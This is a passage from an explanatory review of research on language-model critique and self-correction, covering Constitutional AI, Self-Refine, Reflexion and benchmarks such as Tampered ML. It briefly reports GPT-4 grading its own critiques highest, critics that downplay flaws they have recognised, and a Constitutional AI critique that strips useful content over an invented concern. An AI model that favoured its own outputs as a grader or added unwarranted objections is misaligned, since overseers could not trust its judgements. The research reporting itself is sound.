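Critiques with higher scores led to better revisions, which supports the scoring. Averaged over the models tested, revision succeeded 43.7% of the time with human-edited critiques and 14.4% of the time with no critique (direct refinement). Models' own critiques did no better than direct refinement.

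But GPT-4 was given the correct answers when it drafted the maths and code critiques. Some critiques may have passed on the answer, like the one that states that n is 152. The experiment shows that a good enough critique can help correct many answers, but not how much of the benefit came from the explanation.

### When another model marks the critique

A program can check a verdict or a step number, but a person or a model has to judge whether an explanation is right. People are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model. This brings back the original problem, because a grader that can't detect an error can't distinguish a true critique from a convincing false one.

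Lan and colleagues had GPT-4 score critiques and compared its scores with people's. The correlation was 0.66 when GPT-4 could see a human-edited reference critique and 0.47 when it couldn't, compared with an average of 0.79 for people. A reference helps a great deal, but a grader that relies on it may mark a critic down for pointing out a real flaw that the reference leaves out.

In one experiment, GPT-4 drafted the reference critiques, which people then revised, and graded the models' critiques against them. It gave its own critiques the highest score, 7.84 out of 10 on a scale where the reference counted as 8, and the next best model got 6.03. GPT-4 may well have been the best critic available, but the experiment can't show whether it scored highest because of skill or because it favoured critiques like its own. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to judge whether explanations matched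 the experts', and they acknowledge that it may have favoured some styles of explanation. They also tested Claude models.

Lan and colleagues tested models as graders of critiques and compared their scores with people's. The average correlation across all the models was 0.23 for critiques of maths and code, but only 0.03 for critiques of translations, summaries and other open-ended answers, where people need model graders most. GPT-4 did far better than average.

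Comparing the wording of model and human critiques doesn't reliably measure critique ability either. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compared aesthetic critiques from nine models with critiques by people, using four automatic measures of similarity. On two of the measures, every model resembled the human critics more than the human critics resembled one another, but no model did on the other two. The paper attributes the first result to the measures themselves, one of which mainly detects whether two texts share a topic.

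### Current models and flawed research designs

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this difficulty by planting the flaw themselves. A model reconstructs the plan of an experiment from a published machine learning paper, then edits it to introduce one flaw, such as giving one method more tuning than the method it is compared with. The edit typically changes about 2% of a roughly 1,050-word plan. The critic sees both plans and must choose the sounder one. It judges each of the 1,858 pairs twice, once in each order.

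| Model | Right in both orders | Right per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.9% | About 86–88% |

Claude Fable 5 reached 79.6% in both orders on the pairs it answered, or 73.5% if its refusals count as errors.

When a critic was right in only one order, the sound plan had usually come first. Another model read the critics' reasoning in these cases and found that 85.5% of the time they had named the planted flaw and explained correctly why it mattered, so lucky guessing doesn't explain the pattern. With the order reversed, the same critics chose the flawed plan. One critic objected when a plan left failed cases out of its win rate, then praised the same omission after the plans switched places.

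Such a critic can recognise a flaw and still give it too little weight. Critics also preferred flawed plans because the plans were more specific, disclosed a problem or followed common practice. Telling two of the models that one plan contained a flaw made them more accurate on a set of hard pairs, and naming the type of flaw helped further.

An overseer usually has only one plan to judge and no sound version to compare it with. When the critics scored each plan separately from 0 to 100, Opus 5, the best model, gave the sound plan the higher score 68.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than when it compared the plans directly.

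These figures may understate what the models can do. The researchers removed pairs that were easy for some models, and they estimate from reviews by people with graduate training that only 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. Among reviewed pairs that three strong models all missed, the share was 66%. Some apparent mistakes are therefore probably reasonable disagreements. But real research plans may be harder to critique, because they can have several flaws at once and nobody knows in advance where they are.

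Two other benchmarks test whether models point out a problem when nobody has asked for a critique. In *RPCBench* (2026), users ask for recommendations but include a flawed premise. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each raised the problem in about 60% of cases, and when they did, they scored around 0.9 out of 1 for locating it. *MMPCBench* (2026) tested slightly older models that accept images as well as text, and on average they responded critically to only a third of flawed inputs. *FindTheFlaws*, by contrast, told models to look for errors, and they rejected many correct solutions. The way a person frames a request, as well as what the model can recognise, can therefore lead it to criticise too much or too little.

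### Does critique skill grow with general ability?

Larger and more capable models are generally better at critique. In 2023, Luo and colleagues found that small and medium-sized models judged answers at about chance level, and only the largest PaLM-2 model did clearly better on maths and misconceptions. That model scored only 54% on code, which it couldn't run. Lin and colleagues found that models that answered more questions correctly also tended to judge answers better. In Lan and colleagues' tests, the average score for written critiques rose from 4.05 to 4.81 to 5.57 as Qwen models grew from 7 to 14 to 72 billion parameters. This fits the 2022 finding that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of summaries. *Tampered ML* found the same pattern in recent models. More reasoning time improved every model whose reasoning effort the researchers varied, but Opus 5 at its lowest setting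 matched or beat most of the others at their best.

Critique ability also depends on training. Phi-2, a small model trained largely on textbook-style material, answered 45% of Lin and colleagues' questions correctly but was a much worse critic than models that answered about as many correctly. Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on critiques, slightly outscored the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model in *CriticEval*. In *MMPCBench*, a model's family was a better predictor than its size of how readily it raised problems.

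Better answers were harder to critique in *CriticEval*, as summaries from larger models had been in 2022. Subtle errors made up 48% of the errors in good answers, compared with only 9% in poor ones. Larger models were not always better at self-critique. PaLM-2 models of all sizes did about as well as chance when judging their own answers to the misconception questions. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned a falsehood will repeat it when checking its answer, but can catch a slip in arithmetic.

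Lin and colleagues found that some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers about as well as the stronger model judged its own, or better. A different model may therefore catch more errors in an answer than the stronger model that wrote it.

### From maths and code to open-ended work

None of these benchmarks involved training a critic on maths or code and then testing it on open-ended work, so the evidence on whether the skill carries over is indirect. The best comparison comes from Recchia and colleagues, who tested the same models in several fields. For surgery and law, the models judged single sentences in longer arguments. The second figure is the share of flawed sentences for which the models' explanation matched the experts'.

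| Model | Code: right verdict | Surgery: right verdict / explanation | Law: right verdict / explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.2% | 91.2% / 81.9% | 71.8% / 45.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.9% | 87.3% / 81.5% | 89.0% / 81.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.2% | 85.2% / 77.3% | 80.9% / 80.1% |

o3-mini, the best critic of code, was also the best at surgery verdicts but the worst of these three critics at law. The use of a Claude grader can't fully explain the law result, because o3-mini also trailed on legal verdicts, which need no grader. The law set has only 40 arguments about ten questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, results on code would have been a poor basis for choosing a critic for legal work.

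Narrow training may not carry over even to harder problems in the same field. Zheng and colleagues tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Most of the reward models available at the time did poorly on problems harder than those in the standard school and competition sets, and general models prompted to write critiques did better.

Scores from different fields are also hard to compare. In *CriticEval*, critiques of open-ended answers averaged 4.92 out of 10, and critiques of maths and code averaged 3.19. Models may have been better at critiquing open-ended work, or GPT-4 may have marked those critiques more generously because their mistakes were harder to identify. *Tampered ML* tests one kind of open-ended judgement more reliably because its flaws were planted. Its best critic, shown one plan at a time, scored the sound version higher than the flawed one only about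 two times in three.

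## How critique became a way to revise answers

Researchers first used revision to test critiques. As one test of whether their critic's comments on summaries were useful, Saunders and colleagues gave a comment back to the model that had written the summary and checked whether its next version improved. Within a year, other researchers had made the improved version the goal, and people no longer had to read the critiques.

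### The 2022 refinement experiment

The same model wrote the summary, the critiques and the new version. With critiques, the procedure had four steps:

1. The model wrote a summary.
2. It wrote several critiques of that summary, and the researchers kept the one that the model itself scored as most helpful.
3. It rewrote the summary using that critique.
4. The researchers compared the two versions using the model's own estimate of how likely each was to contain a flaw, and kept the better one.

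The last step matters because some first drafts have nothing wrong with them, and a forced rewrite could only make those worse.

For the largest models, the result beat the original summary more often than not. Small models gained little or nothing, so a model has to be fairly capable before it can use a critique of its own work. When the researchers removed the last step and accepted every rewrite, small models did exceptionally badly.

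Rewriting an answer with a critique seemed to work better than direct refinement, where the model tries to improve its answer without one, but only when the researchers had picked a good critique from several. Choosing from a larger number seemed to help further, though the results were noisy.

Writing eight critiques takes roughly as much computation as writing eight answers, so a fair test should compare critiques with other uses of that computation. Saunders and colleagues tried two. In one, the model wrote eight summaries from scratch and kept the one it judged least likely to be flawed, which did about as well as revising with the best critique. In the other, it wrote eight direct refinements of the same summary and again kept the best, which did at least as well as using critiques, and possibly better.

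All three methods use the model's own scores to choose among candidates, so some of the benefit credited to critiques probably came from that choice. This fits the study's other finding that the models' verdicts on summaries contained information missing from their critiques. The experiment showed that large models could improve their summaries, but not that writing down the flaw was the best way to do it.

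### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Six months later, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used critiques to produce training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label which answers were harmful. People supplied only a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a few examples of how to apply them.

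They started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it would go along with most harmful requests. In one of their examples, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for the purpose (which it has made up). The procedure continues as follows:

1. A fixed instruction asks the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
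2. A second instruction asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against hacking the wifi and warns of legal trouble.
3. The researchers discard the first answer and the critique, and pair the new answer with the user's original question.

Training on many such pairs teaches a model to give the revised answer straight away. The pairs include the revised answer but not the critique used to write it.

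The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of about 183,000 prompts, roughly three-quarters of them written by a model. Each round used one of 16 principles, chosen at random. They then trained a fresh pretrained model on the revisions from every round, along with ordinary helpful answers. This model was less harmful than one trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. A second stage, which used reinforcement learning, closed that gap. That stage didn't need critiques, because a model only had to choose the less harmful of two answers.

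Bai and colleagues also tested whether the first stage needed critiques. They asked the model for a rewrite without a critique, then scored both kinds of revision with a reward model trained on human judgements of harm. For smaller models, revisions that followed a critique scored better. For large models, the critique made no noticeable difference, although scores were always slightly higher with it.

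When the researchers read samples from their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, they found that many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. In one published sample, a user asks for advice on shoplifting. The first revision makes nearly all the useful changes, removing the advice and suggesting food banks. In the second critique, the model calls this answer perfect. In the third, it complains that the answer should point out that theft is illegal, which the answer already does. In the fourth, it objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, though no child appears in the conversation, and the last revision removes that talk.

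Large models could do without the critique, probably because the instruction to rewrite already describes what to remove. A model told to take out anything illegal doesn't need a separate comment saying that shoplifting is illegal. But when a summary leaves out an important event, an instruction to improve it doesn't identify what is missing.

Model size seems to matter in opposite ways in the two studies. Small models couldn't use critiques to improve summaries, but critiques helped them remove harmful content. This may be because harmful advice is usually easy to recognise and delete, so even a small model can act on a comment about it.

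With each round of revision, harmlessness scores rose but helpfulness scores fell. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques in their main experiments because critiques might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect and help it find subtler harms.

### Correction without critiques

A month before *Constitutional AI*, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* that a model could learn to correct answers without critiques. They left the generator unchanged and trained a second model, called the corrector, to improve the generator's drafts.

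They needed pairs of worse and better answers to learn from, and they made these automatically. The generator wrote many answers to each question, and a program scored them, for example by checking whether a maths solution gave the right result. Any lower-scoring answer could then be paired with a higher-scoring one to the same question. The chance of choosing a pair for training was proportional to

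exp(α × improvement in score + β × similarity of the two answers),

where α and β are settings that the researchers choose. The first term favours large improvements, and the second favours small edits, so that the corrector learns to repair a draft and not to replace it. The corrector's own attempts then joined the pool, and the process repeated.

In one example, a woman has saved $500 and buys two concert tickets at $100 each and three at $50 each. The question is how much she has left. The generator's program adds up the ticket prices and prints 350, the amount she spent. The corrector changes one line, without explaining the error, so that the program subtracts the cost from 500 and prints 150.

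On GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, the corrector raised a small model's accuracy from 8.6% to 21.3%. The same corrector also raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3, more than a hundred times its size, from 36.8% to 45.0%. In the GPT-3 test, the researchers applied it only to answers they already knew were wrong, so it couldn't make a correct answer wrong.

They also tried giving the corrector written feedback, such as an instruction to subtract 3. On an easier set of maths problems, this raised accuracy from 74.3% to 81.8%. But GPT-3 was shown the correct solution when it wrote the comments, and the researchers warn that it may have given the solution away. The experiment shows that a corrector can use good comments, but not whether a model can write them without seeing the solution.

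### Self-Refine: the loop without training

Saunders and colleagues needed thousands of human critiques, and Welleck and colleagues had to train a corrector for each task. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) required no training. It prompted a single model to write an answer, then to give feedback on it, and then to rewrite it. Each of the three prompts contained a few worked examples.

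If M is the model and x is the task, the method runs:

1. **Write:** y₀ = M(writing prompt, x).
2. **Give feedback:** fₜ = M(feedback prompt, x, yₜ).
3. **Check whether to stop.** If so, return yₜ.
4. **Rewrite:** yₜ₊₁ = M(rewriting prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ), then go back to step 2.

The loop stops after a set number of rounds, at most four in the main experiments, or when the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score. The rewriting prompt includes all earlier drafts and comments so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The examples in the feedback prompt teach the model to give feedback that is specific, pointing to particular words or lines, and actionable, proposing a change.

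In one example, a user talking about hobbies says they are very interested in playing table tennis. The model first replies that this sounds like fun, that it isn't very good at table tennis itself, and that the game must be a great way to socialise and stay active. It then scores this reply out of three on each of ten qualities, for a total of 20 out of 30. It gives full marks for relevance and fluency but only one point for being informative, because the reply contains nothing about how to play. The new reply fixes this by recommending beginner tutorials on YouTube. However, it also asks whether the user has ever tried table tennis, which is odd because the user has just mentioned it as a hobby.

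A later draft can also be worse than an earlier one. When the model invented an acronym for a long title, its four attempts scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. The third was harder to pronounce and spell than the second. For acronyms, the program therefore kept the highest-scoring draft instead of the last one.

### Where Self-Refine helped

Madaan and colleagues tested seven tasks with three OpenAI models. The table shows four of the tasks and the two newer models.

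| Task and measure | ChatGPT: first answer | ChatGPT: after Self-Refine | GPT-4: first answer | GPT-4: after Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation: share of comparisons won | 40.1% | 59.9% | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Sentences with 20 to 30 required words: coverage | 44.0% | 67.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making programs faster: share of programs improved | 23.9% | 27.5% | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School maths: share solved | 74.8% | 75.0% | 92.9% | 93.1% |

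The conversation figures make the improvement look larger than it was. A language model chose the better of the first and refined replies, so the shares of comparisons won by each version add up to 100%, and each would have been about 50% if refinement had made no difference. The published gain of 49.2 points for GPT-4 is the difference between these two shares, not a rise in quality from 25 to 75. People who judged 100 of these pairs also favored refinement. They preferred GPT-4's refined reply 54 times and its first reply 16 times, and rated the rest equal.

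The prompt used to write the first replies also put them at a disadvantage. The published version lists the qualities a reply should have, but it describes an interesting reply with the words "The response is not interesting" and an engaging one as not very engaging. One of its sample replies is "That's just the way it is." Some of the improvement may have come from replacing these instructions with clearer ones. Researchers later re-tested several self-correction methods with stricter comparisons.

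The gain on sentences with required words is easier to explain, because checking which of 30 given words are missing from a sentence is much easier than fitting them all in at the first attempt. In the feedback step, the model had to identify the missing words and judge whether the sentence made sense. Averaged over the three models, coverage rose from 29.0% to 40.3% after one round and to 49.7% after three.

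School maths was the clear failure. GPT-3.5, the third model, didn't improve at all, and the other two gained 0.2 points, far less than the margin of error. They improved so little because the feedback missed most of the mistakes. ChatGPT said that everything looked good for 94% of the solutions, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Since it criticised only 6% of the solutions, it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones.

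The models could fix some of their mistakes when the researchers used the correct answers to limit revision to wrong solutions. The gains then rose to 4.8 points for GPT-3.5, 1.4 for ChatGPT and 0.7 for GPT-4. An appendix describes using correct answers to guide the maths loop more generally, so it's unclear whether even the gains of 0.2 points were unaided.

### Did the feedback matter?

A second attempt might improve an answer even without a critique, so Madaan and colleagues also had the models rewrite their answers with no feedback, or with only a general comment such as "Improve the efficiency of the code". ChatGPT made 23.9% of the programs faster on its first attempt. This rose to 24.8% after rewriting without feedback, 26.0% with general feedback and 27.5% with specific feedback. This order fits with the critique helping, but each figure has a margin of error of about three points,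 so the differences could be due to chance.

The evidence was stronger when the task was to turn a positive review into a negative one, or the reverse. Specific feedback scored 43.2 on this task, general feedback scored 31.2, and rewriting without feedback failed completely. In another test, people compared the refined output with four separate first attempts and preferred the refined one, which suggests that the gain came from more than having extra chances at a good answer.

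When refinement failed, the cause was usually bad feedback. The researchers read 35 failed cases from coding and maths. In 33% the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested the wrong fix. In only 6% was the feedback good but the answer poorly rewritten.

As in 2022, a weak model couldn't run the loop of feedback and rewriting. Vicuna-13B often failed to produce feedback in the right format, and when the researchers gave it good feedback, it tended to repeat its answer or invent a conversation. When ChatGPT did the feedback and rewriting instead, Vicuna's maths accuracy rose from 24.2% to 40.5%. ChatGPT could solve 74.8% of the same problems by itself, so someone with access to both models would have done better to use ChatGPT alone.

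Self-Refine is now often grouped with other ways of using more computation to answer a question. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a technique that lets a model "think twice (or more)". On that view, it should be compared with other uses of the same computation, as Saunders and colleagues had done for critiques.

### Reflexion: lessons from failed attempts

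Self-Refine needs a draft to edit, and an agent that has spent thirty moves searching the wrong rooms doesn't have one. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Labash and Gopinath, 2023), from the same month, proposed having such an agent write down what went wrong and start again.

The agent in the experiments alternates between written reasoning and actions, a method called ReAct. If it fails a task, a language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short lesson. The agent keeps up to three of these lessons in memory. The environment then resets, and the agent tries the same task again with the lessons in its prompt. The model itself does not change, so the agent learns only through these lessons.

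One of the tasks takes place in a simulated room described in text, where the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It finds both on desk 1 and picks up the mug, but then goes to desk 2 to look for a lamp. There is no lamp there, but the agent tries twice to switch one on and fails. In its lesson, it writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt it goes to desk 1, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds. Without lessons, the agent needed six attempts.

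The lesson's diagnosis was wrong, because the order didn't matter. On its successful attempt, the agent took the mug first, contrary to its own advice. The lesson helped by recording where the lamp was. Its wording closely follows a sample lesson that the researchers had put in the prompt, about a bowl and a lamp that was also on desk 1, so the agent may have adapted the sample more than it worked out its own mistake. A reflection can evidently help by preserving a useful fact even when it explains the failure poorly.

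Across 134 tasks of this kind, the agent solved 63% on the first attempt and 97% after 12 attempts with reflection, compared with 75% when it retried without reflection. On 100 questions that required searching Wikipedia, reflection raised its success rate from 32% to just over half, while the agent without reflection started at 34% and did not improve with retries. On a simulated shopping site, reflection hardly helped, raising success from 33% to 35%, compared with 34% for plain retries. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't writing useful lessons. They attributed this to the site's poor search engine, which the agent couldn't overcome by changing its plan.

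These figures count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, and the agent doesn't have to judge whether it has succeeded. The simulated room reported success or failure, and for the Wikipedia questions a program compared each answer with the correct one. Reflexion is therefore not intrinsic self-correction, in which a model relies only on its own judgement. It suits tasks where an external check, such as a test for code, can detect failure. Developers still use the design for agents. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) combines it with ReAct and keeps the limit of three stored lessons.

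The five methods differ in what guides the revision and in what the model learns from outside:

| Study | What guides the new version | Who or what revises | Outside information about errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, June 2022 | The model's own critique | The same model, trained on human critiques and revisions | None during revision |
| Welleck and colleagues, November 2022 | Usually only the draft | A separately trained corrector | Scores during training |
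| Bai and colleagues, December 2022 | The model's own critique, based on a written principle | The same model, by prompting | None during revision |
| Madaan and colleagues, March 2023 | The model's own feedback | The same model, by prompting | None, except in some maths tests |
| Shinn and colleagues, March 2023 | Lessons from failed attempts | The same agent, starting again | Success or failure of each attempt |

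### What these methods owe to oversight research

The papers on critique and revision give a complicated account of where their ideas came from. A 2024 survey of self-correction lends some support to a simpler history, in which alignment researchers invented critiques to help people and others then used them to improve answers. The survey credits Saunders and colleagues with the hypothesis behind the field, that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them.

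The link to *Constitutional AI* is the best documented. In that paper, Bai and colleagues call the methods of Saunders and colleagues "very similar" to their own critique-and-revise step. They also present their work as a way to supervise AI with less human effort, and cite amplification and debate as earlier proposals with that aim. But they describe two other papers on natural-language feedback as equally similar, and acknowledging a similarity doesn't prove that one method came from the other.

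Self-Refine draws on more varied earlier work. Madaan and colleagues list the 2022 study among "learned refiners", meaning systems that need training to revise, but they say the closest earlier work is probably the trained corrector of Welleck and colleagues. Sean Welleck is also an author of Self-Refine. The paper also discusses programs that repair code using a compiler's error messages and models that learned from edits to Wikipedia. Its opening argument cites research from the 1960s to the 1980s on how people solve problems, write and create, and does not depend on the problem of supervising AI. The example it gives is a person who drafts "Send me the data ASAP" and then thinks of a politer way to ask.

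The Self-Refine paper overstates its originality at one point, where it describes its method as the only one in which a model gives feedback on its own output and then uses that feedback to revise. Saunders and colleagues had already trained a single model to do both, and Bai and colleagues had done it with prompts alone. Self-Refine added a general recipe that worked on many kinds of task without any training, and experiments that showed where it failed.

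Welleck and colleagues cite the 2022 study mainly to contrast it with their own, in which the corrector does not require collecting human critiques. The Reflexion paper cites neither Saunders and colleagues nor *Constitutional AI*. It builds on ReAct and on earlier agents that people had to correct by hand, and its stated aim is to remove the need for human correction. Madaan and colleagues describe Reflexion as concurrent with their own work.

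The documented connections are therefore between the summary study and *Constitutional AI*, which came later, and between the trained corrector and the later Self-Refine. Reflexion seems to have been developed independently. People have always revised their drafts, and by early 2023 language models followed instructions well enough that several groups could ask one to comment on its own work and get useful comments. The most distinctive contribution of Saunders and colleagues was to ask whether a model can recognize errors in its work that its critiques leave out, and to compare critiques with other ways of using the same amount of computation.

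The difference in origins also affected what counted as a good critique. Madaan and colleagues read cases of successful refinement and found that a third of the feedback in them was partly wrong, which they treat as a sign that the method is robust. That is reasonable when the aim is a better answer, but the same feedback could have misled a human rater.

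## Does a model improve its answers by criticising them unaided?

In the Self-Refine experiments, ChatGPT approved most of its own wrong maths solutions and so left them uncorrected. A model can also change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured the combined effect of both mistakes in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without any test result, search result or label that shows whether the model's first answer was right.

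### Repaired and spoiled answers

Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly, then reviews every answer. It spoils a share h of the right answers and repairs a share r of the wrong ones. Its accuracy after revision is

a − ah + (1 − a)r,

so revision helps only when (1 − a)r > ah. The same condition decides whether a person reviewing a model's answers does better than the model alone.

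As with human reviewers, the condition is harder to meet when the first answers are more accurate.

| Accuracy before revision | Share of wrong answers the model must repair to gain anything, if it spoils 5% of the right ones |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 5% |
| 75% | More than 15% |
| 90% | More than 45% |
| 96% | Even 100% is not enough |

### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues had each model answer a question, review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. They tested GPT-3.5 on full sets of school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA), and GPT-4 on 200 questions from each.

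In one maths problem, a host invites 16 guests and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest, at $2 a bag, because a quarter of guests don't turn up. GPT-3.5 reduced the number of guests to 12 and then multiplied by 0.75 again, which gave $18. When it reviewed this answer, it removed the second reduction and reached the correct total of $24. In another problem, a man eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days. When asked to find problems with this answer, it reported a calculation error that wasn't there and gave a wrong total.

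The table gives results for runs with and without labels (the correct answers). With labels, the researchers stopped the revision as soon as the model had the right answer.

| Model and questions | First answer | After two rounds without labels | After revision with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
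| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 maths questions correctly at first, but only 178 after criticising its own answers. It had only nine wrong answers to correct, and must have changed at least 13 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-3.5 did worst on the common-sense questions, possibly because the wrong options often look relevant and asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of them.

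The wording of that request affected the size of the loss. "Find problems with your answer" implies that there are some. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, its maths accuracy went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. For that model, the experiments give good evidence that revision didn't improve accuracy, but little evidence that it necessarily reduced it.

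### Why earlier results looked better

Several earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced these gains to three problems in how researchers had run the tests.

Reflexion and a method called RCI used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. This sets h to zero, because the model never revises a right answer. The model can also infer that any answer it is asked to revise is wrong, which helps on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that picked at random from the options it hadn't tried would fix half of its errors in two rounds. Guessing this way would have raised GPT-3.5's score to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its answers.

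Revision uses several model calls per question, so a fair comparison is with other methods that use the same number. In one form of debate, three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise. With two rounds of revision, this produces nine answers per question, and GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on school maths. It scored 88.2% with self-consistency, which here meant sampling nine independent answers and taking the most common one.

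**Weak first prompts.** Self-Refine raised ChatGPT's coverage to 67.0% on a task of writing sentences with required words, but its first prompt did not clearly say that the text had to include every word. The feedback prompt then asked which words were missing. When Huang and colleagues added an instruction to include all the words to the first prompt, coverage on the first attempt rose to 81.8%, and applying Self-Refine's revision step lowered it to 75.1%. Much of the original gain therefore came from telling the model what the task was, although it had looked like a case of checking being easier than writing.

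### What a fair test requires

In their 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues turned these objections into conditions for a fair test. They separated two questions that earlier papers had often mixed together. The first is whether a model can improve its own best answer unaided. To test this, researchers must use the same model and information throughout, withhold the correct answers, and put as much effort into the first prompt as into the revision prompt. The second is whether self-correction is better than other methods, which requires comparing it with strong alternatives such as voting.

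The survey found no major study that met the conditions for unaided improvement on general tasks. Even *Constitutional AI* did not meet them, because its first prompt did not ask the model to avoid harmful content. This is a fair objection to using the paper as evidence that models can correct themselves, but it matters less for the paper's actual purpose, which was to produce training data.

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was the critique, since models could usually fix an error once they had reliable feedback about it. They expected unaided correction to work only where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model listing politicians born in New York might include some who were born elsewhere. It can then ask separately where each person was born, which is easier than producing a correct list. Other answers can be checked against a stated rule. In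 the Game of 24, a player combines four given numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, and anyone can check a proposed solution by doing the arithmetic.

### Has the verdict changed?

Later studies have reported clear gains from unaided revision, but most have at least one of the problems that Huang and colleagues identified.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on common sense, maths and code. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy by 5.3 points on GSM8K and 6.7 on a harder maths set. Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to check its own answer, gave similar gains. But Reflexion without outside tools lowered accuracy by 18.8 points on GSM8K.

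The largest gains were on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where Self-Refine added 22.1 points. These gains are suspect because the models' first attempts averaged only 18.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on GPQA's usual four-option questions. Something was probably wrong with the first prompt or the answer extraction, and revision may have fixed that rather than errors in the science. The main comparison also lacks a majority-vote baseline that uses the same amount of computation.

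In a separate, more useful test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised both right and wrong answers using Chain-of-Verification. Tie and colleagues describe the rate at which it corrected wrong answers as high and the rate at which it spoiled right ones as low. The last column applies those rates to the model's published baseline accuracy.

| Questions | First accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Resulting change |
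|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 points |
| AQUA (maths) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 points |
| HotpotQA (trivia in several steps) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 points |

On HotpotQA, the model repaired more than half of its errors and gained almost nothing.

The best evidence for unaided improvement comes from planning. In the Google DeepMind study *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) used Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time into a target arrangement. The puzzle has explicit rules. For example, the hand can't pick up a block that has another on top.

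The same model plans and checks:

1. It writes a plan.
2. It goes through the plan move by move. For each move it looks up the rule, decides whether the move is allowed, and writes down the new arrangement.
3. It declares the plan correct or wrong.
4. If it declares the plan wrong, the plan and the critique go into the next prompt, and the model tries again, up to ten times.

In one example, the plan puts block 3 on block 2 and block 5 on block 3, then tries to pick up block 2. The critique identifies this move as illegal because block 3 is in the way. Two attempts later, the model reaches the target but ends with a needless illegal move, which the critique also identifies.

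Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% of the puzzles with its first plan and 85.5% after this process. When the model wrote five critiques of each plan and took the majority verdict, it solved 89.3%. With a program that checked the plans perfectly, it would have solved only 91.5%. On a package-delivery task, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 93.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also gained more than 20 points on Blocksworld, but the smaller Gemma 2 did not improve.

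The kinds of mistakes the model made help explain these gains. It revised a plan only if it had rejected it, and it very rarely rejected a correct one, so it almost never made a correct plan wrong. Its usual mistake was to accept a wrong plan, which left the answer no worse than if it hadn't revised at all.

Self-critique helped much more when the prompt told the model how to check its plan. On slightly harder puzzles, full instructions raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. Accuracy reached 74.4% without the puzzle's rules in the critique prompt, and 64.0% when the researchers also removed the instructions for checking a move. A general request to evaluate the plan carefully raised accuracy only from 56.1% to 57.5%, well within the margin of error.

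Bohnet and colleagues did not use labels to decide when to stop, which avoids the most serious of the three problems. But the planning prompt told the model to provide only the plan, while the critique prompt let it work through every move. Letting the model do the same working in its first answer might have produced some of the gain without any revision. The method also used about six model calls per puzzle, or 14 with five critiques, and the study did not test how well the model would do with the same number of independent plans. A simple vote would suit this task poorly, since two correct plans can differ, but the model could have written several plans and kept one that passed its own check.

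### Is it the critique or the second attempt?

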